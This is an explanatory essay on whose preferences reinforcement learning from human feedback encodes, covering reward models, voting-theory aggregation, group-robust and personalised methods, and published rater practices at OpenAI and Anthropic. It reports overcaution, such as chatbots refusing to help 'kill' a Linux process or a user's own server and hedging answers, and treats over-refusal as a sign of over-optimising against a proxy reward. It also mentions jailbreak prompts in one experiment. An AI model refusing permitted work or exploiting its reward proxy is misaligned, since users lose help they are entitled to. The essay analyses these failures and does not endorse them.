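# Whose preferences reinforcement learning from human feedback reflects: raters, developers or legal risk-avoidance

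## How human ratings become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot write down as a formula, such as whether a reply is helpful or tactful. OpenAI established the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made RLHF famous. The judgements come mostly from paid workers, called raters, labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Raters follow written instructions from the developer, which has to consider customers, regulators and possible lawsuits. So when a chatbot declines to say how many painkillers a person may take in a day, it is not obvious whether the refusal reflects the raters' preferences, the developer's, or legal risk-avoidance, meaning an attempt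 to reduce the developer's risk of lawsuits, fines or regulatory action.

### From a rater's choice to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, where the untuned model may carry on with the capital of Germany and the capital of Italy. Before RLHF, developers correct this with instruction fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies.

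In an invented example, a user asks a model, "What is the most of this painkiller I can safely take in a day?" The model writes two answers. Answer A gives the daily maximum and warns the user to count other medicines with the same ingredient. Answer B declines to give medical advice and recommends a pharmacist. A rater marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so allows no ties, but its researchers then kept only which answer won. A large collection of such records is called preference data. Lambert points out that the winning answer isn't necessarily correct, because the rater judges it only against the alternative. If both answers gave the wrong maximum, one of them would still win.

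Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so the developer trains a stand-in for them. This is the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The usual way to fit it assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

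Here *x* is the prompt, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two answers to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both does not change it.

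Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' recorded choices. The penalty for each pair of answers is −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>). If answer A currently scores one point higher than answer B, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chose A and about 1.31 when the rater chose B, and the adjustment is larger in the second case. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so a pharmacist's choice and a tired student's choice count equally unless someone decides to weight them differently.

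In the last step the language model writes fresh answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters mostly chose B on questions about medicines, the model will tend to send people to pharmacists, quite possibly about drugs that no rater ever saw mentioned. (Some developers skip the reward model and train on the preference pairs directly. That changes the machinery and leaves the source of the judgements where it was.)

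Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences and optimising too hard against it exploits its errors. Lambert lists hedging, constant apology and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) among the common signs of excessive optimisation, and treats their exact cause as an open question. Some of a chatbot's caution may therefore be a side effect that no rater, manager or lawyer wanted, which makes it harder to trace a refusal to anyone's preferences.

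### Where someone's judgement enters

The developer usually starts by choosing the mix of prompts, although in some set-ups raters write their own while chatting with the model. The developer's model also writes the candidate answers, because developers get better results from ratings of their current models' text. This limits which preferences raters can express, since a rater who sees two refusals to a question about a dose cannot show that they wanted the model to give it.

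The next step is hiring raters. Many developers buy ratings from data vendors, which recruit and manage the raters, though the developer can set admission tests. OpenAI, for instance, screened InstructGPT's raters partly on how often they agreed with its researchers. The developer and vendor then agree on the rater guidelines, the written instructions for judging answers. Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, but they still don't cover every case. If the guidelines require answers to be both helpful and safe but don't mention painkillers, a rater judging an answer about painkillers must use their own discretion to decide which matters more.

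Whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values is poorly understood. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) raised the question in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, and Lambert's 2026 textbook still lists it as open, in the same words.

The developer or vendor also shapes the ratings by designing the interface, including whether it allows ties, how many answers it shows at once, and whether it asks for one overall verdict or separate marks for accuracy and tone. The developer then checks quality. It can compare raters' choices with its own staff's answers or with other raters' choices, and discard work or drop raters that fall short. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which data arrives weekly over roughly six weeks and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Each decision to discard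 helps determine which raters' judgements count. The developer also does this when it combines the judgements of raters who disagree into one score. Lambert and colleagues note that developers do not always document how they adjust for differences between raters.

More recently, developers have also used AI graders, models that judge answers in a rater's place, usually by written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, researchers gave a model a written principle and had it pick the better of two answers. A principle that favoured sending people to a pharmacist could settle thousands of comparisons without a human rater. The power would lie with whoever wrote the principle, though the grader's reading of it would also depend on its earlier training. Developers may also publish and train towards a behaviour specification, a statement of how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.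 Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of one AI comparison at under a cent. Yet leading companies still value human preference data, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI feedback used to train any current model.

On this tally, the rater fully controls only the choice between the answers on the screen, while the developer or its contractor controls nearly everything else in the process. This supports a presumption that the model reflects the developer's preferences, but raters' many small choices under vague guidelines could still add up to a pattern the developer never planned.

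### System prompts and filters

A refusal may come from training, a system prompt or a safety filter, and a user cannot tell which from the refusal alone. A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business building on its model, places before the conversation, such as an instruction to avoid medical advice. It changes the output without changing the model's parameters. A safety filter is separate software, often another model, that intercepts the user's message or the reply. A developer can change either one quickly without consulting raters.

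In a well-known 2023 example, a user asked a chatbot how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. The chatbot declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about a user's own server. Critics blamed such failures on "too much RLHF". Lambert disagrees, attributing the failures partly to system prompts and, where training played a part, to the developer's data guidelines and how they balanced safety and usefulness. If he is right, even the part of those refusals that came from training reflects the guidelines more than raters' tastes.

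Only behaviour learned in training is direct evidence of whose preferences RLHF reflects. The cleanest test is to run the same model without a system prompt or filter. Any refusal that disappears did not come from the ratings. The refusals that remain come from training, but they may come from instruction fine-tuning or an AI grader rather than from human raters.

### What a rater's choice is supposed to be

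*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers may want raters to play. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the *evidence* role, raters know or reveal something the designers don't know, either a fact about the world or the views of a community, so ignoring them would be irrational. In the *authority* role, raters help decide how the system should behave because they are a representative group of the public, whether or not they are tracking a correct answer. Coyne compares this group to a small legislature and adds that the company must probably consent to be bound by its decisions.

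Each role calls for a different way of running the work. Applied to the painkiller question, Coyne's scheme looks like this:

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the designers would; drop those who diverge | "Which answer fits our policy on medicines?" | Against the designers' own answers, or rater against rater | One winner; treat disagreement as noise |
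| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this dose correct?" | Rater against rater | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people want an answer to this?" | Neither check fits, since real disagreement is part of the finding | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the assistant be allowed to answer this?" | Neither check fits | Fairness decides; majority rule is a starting point |

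Coyne classes the accuracy of a medicine dose under evidence about facts, because designers know no more about it than raters do. That holds only if the raters know something about doses, and Coyne's own hiring rule calls for people with medical or pharmaceutical knowledge. Choosing between answers A and B also involves deciding whether an assistant should state a correct maximum dose to a stranger at all. Reasonable people continue to disagree about that, and for such questions Coyne allows extension or authority but not evidence. A single click combines the two judgements. Coyne would separate the questions and give each its own raters, instructions and pooling. This would take some extra computing, and Coyne concedes the problem of deciding how much weight to give each part.

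Some of the roles that raters can play conflict with each other. A company cannot select raters for agreement with its staff and then claim that they speak for the public, because selecting them that way removes the independence that the claim requires. The roles of extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers only want to get the facts right. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury. When guidelines don't state the role, Coyne expects raters to be inconsistent, with one guessing at company policy while another consults their own conscience. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise its raters' independence while keeping control itself, so that blame for a harmful answer seems to fall on people who had little say.

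### What each answer predicts

If RLHF mainly reflects raters, then replacing the raters while keeping the guidelines should change the model. A model trained on nurses' ratings would answer questions about painkillers differently from one trained on law students' ratings, and the model would show habits that the guidelines don't call for. If RLHF mainly reflects developers, giving the same raters new guidelines should change the model, while replacing the raters under the old guidelines should change it little.

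Unlike raters and developers, legal risk-avoidance is a motive rather than a group of people. Coyne's scheme has no separate role for it and hardly needs one, because a lawyer's worry would reach the rater as one more thing the designers want, probably as a line in the guidelines, and could reach an AI grader the same way. If legal risk-avoidance shapes a model's behaviour, refusals and disclaimers should cluster where a developer could be sued or fined, even when other topics are equally dangerous to the user. They should also shift after a lawsuit or a new law, even without new evidence of harm.

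Raters, developers and lawyers can all influence the same reply. In an answer about medication, legal staff might insist on a referral to a pharmacist, product managers might want the answer kept short, and raters with no instruction about tone might keep choosing the kinder wording. A cautious answer alone doesn't show whose preference it reflects, because raters may like caution, a developer may sincerely want to prevent overdoses, and a lawyer may fear a claim. To tell these influences apart, an investigator has to vary one while holding the others constant, or find documents that record why a rule exists.

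## How pooling ratings decides whose preferences count

When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a single reward model's scores can't agree with all of them, so training fits some raters' choices closely and others' badly. Usually nobody decides whose choices it fits closely. The training penalty is a sum over comparisons, so a rater who judged 500 pairs has ten times the weight of one who judged 50. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model learns a weighted average of different groups' preferences, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback. That share depends on whom the data vendor recruited and who had time to take on more work.

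Training also needs a rule for combining the choices, and the rule it uses turns out to be an old one.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. Developers normally pool many people's choices anonymously, so hidden context is nearly always present. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count.

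The Borda count is a voting method. Each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it, and the most points wins. With pairwise data the equivalent is an answer's average win rate:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *n* is the number of candidate answers and *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of raters who choose *a* over *b*, with *P*(*a* ≻ *a*) set to one half. The reward model scores *a* above *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count.

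Once training has fit the scores to the data as closely as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate matches the rate at which raters chose it. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often raters chose them.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit always exists. No real project meets these conditions, so the theorem describes what training aims at and won't exactly match any particular reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cautions that the comparison with voting is imperfect because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous range of answers and keeps changing as the data comes in.

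### A majority that loses

In an invented example, raters compare three replies to the painkiller question: a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Of the raters, 55% rank them full, cautious, refusal. The other 45% rank them cautious, refusal, full. If all pairs come up equally often, the win rates are:

| Answer | Against full | Against cautious | Against refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
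| Full | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Cautious | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Refusal | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these figures puts the cautious answer about half a point ahead of the full one. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer the cautious answer, when the actual share is 45%.

Without the refusal, the full answer wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although no rater has changed their mind. It also wins with refusals included if they make up less than a tenth of the candidate pool. This assumes that the developer draws both answers in each pair from that pool, and that full and cautious answers are equally common in it. The developer's choice of candidates therefore changes the outcome. A developer whose current model refuses often will collect many comparisons against refusals, and with raters like these, those comparisons favour the cautious reply.

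The full answer is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, because it beats every rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the defeat of such candidates among the Borda count's known failures. Its defeat here isn't obviously a failure, because every rater puts the cautious answer first or second, while 45% put the full answer last. The cautious answer may well be the better outcome if the 55% care only mildly about the extra detail and the others object strongly, but rankings don't record how strongly raters feel.

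Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. In the example, suppose the 55% claimed to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer. The full answer would still score 1.10, but the refusal would score 1.00 and the cautious answer 0.90, so the majority's favourite would win. Slightly more than 35% of all raters would have to misreport for this to work. Paid raters would find that hard to coordinate, because they work separately and the developer checks their choices. An open feedback button is easier to manipulate, since a campaign can recruit people to press it.

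### Pooled scores and average welfare

A common test of a pooling method is average welfare, which is the average value people place on the chosen answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning ranks answers by average welfare when people's valuations vary in the same way around each answer's average. The ranking can depart from average welfare when one answer matters far more to some people than to others.

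Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. To use invented figures, suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less valuable to 80% of users and ten points more valuable to the other 20%. The mention then raises the average value by 1.2 points, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't.

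Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any algorithm that turns such comparisons into one fixed score per answer will misrank average welfare for some population, even with unlimited data. They also accept that average welfare is open to criticism as a standard. The Borda count hurts the low-income students by playing down extreme preferences, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

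Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average welfare a training method can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the best average welfare any permitted model could reach, divided by the average welfare of the model the method produces, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with as little as half the welfare that was available.

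Their assumptions are gentler than those behind the Borda theorem, where each rater always picks the answer they value more. Here each user gives each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, in which β sets how reliably they pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. Users with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the win rates carry some information about how strong preferences are. The analysis takes one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons.

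If each user supplies one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This comes to about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The proof uses a population whose comparisons carry no useful information. Suppose β = 5 and 11% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 89% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. The minority almost always choose the special answer, and the majority choose against it slightly more often than not. These tendencies cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. No method can identify the special answer from these comparisons, although on average it is worth about two and a half times as much as any other.

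Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If training can move the model any distance from its starting point, the distortion is at least about β when β is large. It is never more than the square of the expression above, so at β = 5 it is at most about 6.4. Real training keeps the model near its starting point, and under that limit the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

Rare comparisons cause the exponential growth. Suppose one answer appears in almost every comparison, so the other answers are rarely compared with each other. The reward model fits the common comparisons well and scores the other answers mainly by how they fare against the common one. If the starting model hardly ever writes the common answer, training has to choose among the others using scores that rank them badly. If the two answers in a pair are not independent draws, the distortion can exceed any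 limit that depends on β.

A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use the score. It looks for a model that no permitted alternative beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the painkiller example, it would choose the full answer. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion equals the theoretical minimum even when the model must stay near its starting point.

All these figures describe worst cases constructed for the proofs, so they don't measure how much welfare a typical chatbot loses. Gölz and colleagues also leave partly open how RLHF performs when the starting model writes the candidate responses, which is close to what developers do. Their lower limit is weaker when each user gives several comparisons, because a method could then use the pattern within one person's choices, which anonymous pooling discards.

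### The limits of a single reward

Chakraborty and colleagues describe their main theorem as an impossibility result. They assume that raters fall into a fixed number of groups and that rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features. They compare the model that standard RLHF produces with a model tailored to one group, scoring both by that group's reward. The standard model falls short by at least a minimum amount, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks.

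The word "impossibility" slightly oversells the theorem, because any single model used for everyone, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues go on to propose, will serve some group less well than a model tailored to that group. The useful part of the theorem is the link between a group's size and how badly training serves it.

They tested this by having GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes and training one reward model on the combined ratings. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 49%. At ten to one, it fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the first group was 72%. The effect would probably be weaker with real people, whose tastes overlap more than those of the simulated raters.

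### Juries and the worst-off group

Some training methods keep the disagreement among raters and require someone to decide openly how to handle it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes one for software that detects toxic comments. The model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would judge a new comment. A practitioner then allocates the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly among four racial groups. The software fills the seats at random with raters who match, predicts their verdicts and averages them. It repeats this many times and takes the median result.

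When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries of raters, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times the representation they had in an ordinary toxicity dataset, and non-binary raters 31.5 times. This changed 14% of the classifications. The jury method also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard pooled model.

The practitioner sets the weights, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the practitioner's good intentions. The practitioner can choose jurors only from people already in the dataset whose relevant details were recorded. A chatbot developer who wanted pharmacists and parents of small children to judge answers about painkillers would have to recruit them first. Gordon and colleagues tested a classifier and did not train a chatbot this way, though a jury's predicted verdict could in principle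 replace the reward model's score.

*MaxMin-RLHF* groups raters by their choices, without needing anyone to label the groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts a reward model for each. The software assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour. This comes from the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can by its worst-off members.

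In the test where GPT-4 simulated the raters, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With standard RLHF on ten-to-one data, the figures were 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, on 50 prompts. The software sorted every simulated rater into the right group after four rounds, but the researchers had told it to look for two groups, which was the correct number. With real raters, nobody knows the correct number, and a small group loses its protection if the software merges it into a larger one.

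Deciding which group is worst off is also a problem. Each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero point, because only the gaps between scores matter. Someone therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them, and the choice of scale could change which group is worst off.

Putting the worst-off group first can also harm everyone else. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) acknowledges that this kind of training may lower average performance and proposes a compromise, which minimises

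$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g L_g + \chi \max_{g} L_g$$

*L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the training penalty for group *g*, so a high value means that the model fits the group badly. Setting the parameter χ to 0 gives pure averaging, and setting it to 1 counts only the worst-fitted group. The developer has to choose both χ and the group weights μ<sub>*g*</sub>, with no guidance from the mathematics.

Whether a minority deserves extra weight depends on the raters' role. Coyne thinks group weighting is unlikely to make sense when raters merely extend the designers' judgement, but allows that it may when they supply evidence or hold authority. Coyne also finds majority rule easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues, since the losers on one question may win on the next. A group that differs from the majority on most questions would still lose most of them.

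### Scores with a spread

A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it to output a range of possible scores for each answer, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities over a fixed set of values. The spread reflects disagreement and other hidden context, so it remains even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The pooled data doesn't show which instruction a rater had. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text of the replies explained. For their mean-and-variance model, the figure was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without information about the raters' instructions.

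The researchers then used the spread to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The version with probabilities over fixed values did so for 32%, but when they instead ranked each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

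Ranking by the bottom of the range gives the raters who like an answer least something close to a veto, and the developer sets the strength of that veto by choosing the percentage. In the painkiller example, 45% of raters put the full answer last, so this method would probably favour the cautious one. A model trained this way could become more cautious on contested questions even if no lawyer asked for that.

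### Different answers for different users

Personalised reward models avoid much of the pooling by giving different people different answers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues train an encoder, a network that reads a few of a user's comparisons and summarises their tastes as a set of numbers. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input, and the researchers can train the chatbot to use them too. The method needs several comparisons that the developer knows came from the same person, but no demographic data. Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models predict the preferences of diverse users 10–25% better than existing RLHF approaches.

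Personalisation works less well for users the system knows little about. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a design that relies more on its summary of the user when that summary gives a strong signal and less when it is uncertain. New users therefore get something close to a default, and the developer still has to decide whose preferences shape it.

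A developer can also personalise by group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) do this with one comparison per user in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their software keeps a separate policy (a set of probabilities for giving each answer) for each group. It serves each user a mixture of the policies for all the groups they belong to, such as parents and nurses. After the user's comparison, it adjusts those policies and their weights in the mixture. The researchers proved that, with enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the model may give, the distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss. The number of users required rises as a group's share of the population falls.

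One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the group method and 1.28 with Nash learning applied to everyone. Picking coffees at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning served that group worse than random choice did. In another test, an AI model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in sixteen personas, and the corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36. Both tests involved only a few fixed options, and neither trained a language model.

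A minority left off the list of groups gets no guarantee of its own, so whoever chooses the groups now has much of the power that used to come from setting the weights. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement, partly after looking at a sample of the data, including groups based on age, gender, expertise, having children and working from home.

### The case against personalisation

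A personalised model can entrench its user's views. Someone who distrusts vaccines and keeps choosing replies that express the same distrust will train the model to give more of them. Satisfying a user's preferences may also harm other people. If a parent asks how much painkiller to give a child and prefers confident answers without warnings, the child bears the risk, but the parent's comparisons leave out the child's interests. The usual measures would miss such harm. Brodkey and colleagues judge a group's policy by how much its own members value the answers, so a reply that every member loves gets a perfect score even if it harms somebody outside the group.

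Personalisation leaves the child out, but its defenders have a fair complaint about pooling, which also leaves the child out and gives everyone the majority's views in place of their own. Poddar and colleagues argue that a model that can't adapt to its users may itself be unhelpful or unsafe.

Limiting what users can change is more promising. Coyne's proposal to split a judgement into separate questions would suit this. A developer could let users choose the length, tone and level of detail of an answer about medicines, but keep the dose and the warnings about children the same for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues' method already includes a cruder limit, which keeps each user's policy within a set distance of a common reference. But distance is a poor measure of harm, because a friendlier tone can move a policy further than a wrong dose does.

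A fixed core of rules works well for questions about doses, which have correct answers. It helps less with moral and political questions on which people hold entrenched views. A developer who wants the same standard for everyone on those questions has to take it from someone, and so must again decide how to pool the views of people who disagree.

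## What developers have published about raters, instructions and written rules

OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is the fullest published description of whose preferences a developer used to train a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to any broader "human values". Their appendices show how much the researchers had shaped the raters' contribution to those preferences.

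### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Candidates first took a test in which they flagged text that was toxic, sexual, political or otherwise likely to upset someone, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The final choice was subjective, but the researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and six out of seven for the written replies.

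OpenAI asked prospective raters about cultural groups because it wanted a team that could spot many kinds of offence and, "for legal reasons", could not hire by demographic criteria. The law therefore affected whose preferences entered InstructGPT before rating began, but the concern was about hiring rather than what a chatbot might tell its users.

Selecting raters for agreement suits the role that Coyne calls extension, in which raters stand in for the designers. OpenAI probably didn't hire candidates who often disagreed with its researchers. It trained the raters it hired, gave them detailed written instructions and let them ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small partly to make this contact easier.

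Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures, which leave out half the team.

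### Two sets of priorities

Under the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, raters judge whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. Raters may favour a much more helpful answer that is only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and beyond that use their best judgement.

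A rater who followed these instructions could not reward a fuller answer about painkillers for its helpfulness if it looked even slightly riskier. But OpenAI used the printed instructions for its final evaluations, not for the ratings InstructGPT learned from, so they do not explain the model's caution. While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The alternative was to teach the model to refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues postponed that because the right refusals would vary between applications and the model might start refusing innocent requests too.

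Some habits may have come from instructions that had a stronger effect than the researchers intended. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the unpredictable factors before saying that the pumpkin would be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned the pattern. The researchers did not test this explanation. If they were right, raters applied the developer's instruction too generously, which led to behaviour the developer considered a mistake. The same hedging in an answer about medicines would look like legal caution, but the pumpkin question carries no obvious legal risk.

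### Would other raters have made a different model?

Pairs of OpenAI's raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. If the agreement figure is typical, a different rater would have reversed roughly a quarter of the verdicts in the training data, and the data doesn't show which ones.

Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether this mattered. They hired a second set of raters from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their ratings for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original raters. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tried to predict the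 fifth group's choices. The reward models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they had trained on.

If raters are this interchangeable, the model probably reflects what they had in common, including the instructions, more than any individual's taste. But both checks are weak evidence on contested questions. In one, OpenAI's original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with very different values could agree on that preference. In the other, all five groups had passed the same screening and worked under the same researchers. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree. A better check would use only the comparisons on which raters disagreed.

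### Customers and the company's own policies

Along with raters and researchers, customers influenced InstructGPT by writing most of the prompts whose answers raters judged. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train its reward model, customers wrote 26,584 while trying out earlier versions, and raters wrote the rest. Raters then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a customer building a product might want something its users didn't, such as a model that kept people on the platform for longer. Raters could not see where an answer would be used.

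OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement, adds another influence, "the preferences implicit in our API policies". These policies governed what customers could do with the models. OpenAI did not explain how they affected training, but it reviewed customers' applications before launch. The policies may therefore have limited which products existed and, in turn, which prompts reached the raters. In this way, a company's commercial and legal rules could shape the data even if no rater considered them.

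### Anthropic's looser instructions

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset.

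Anthropic recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and accepted only workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. When the researchers reviewed the work, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these 20 mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also choose well between responses. They did not filter anyone by agreement.

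Bai and colleagues later measured agreement on about 320 examples, and raters and Anthropic's researchers made the same choice about 63% of the time. They call this poor, though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative. The largest reward model, trained to predict raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This may be because training averaged out individual raters' lapses and kept their shared preferences, which were closer to the researchers' own.

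Among well-documented models, this one is the strongest candidate for reflecting its raters, but Anthropic's researchers still made several decisions that raters couldn't affect. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as separate datasets and chose how to mix them. The mix mattered, though less for larger models, because reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of six model families, notes that Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on raters' choices, so users of those sites also influenced the reward models.

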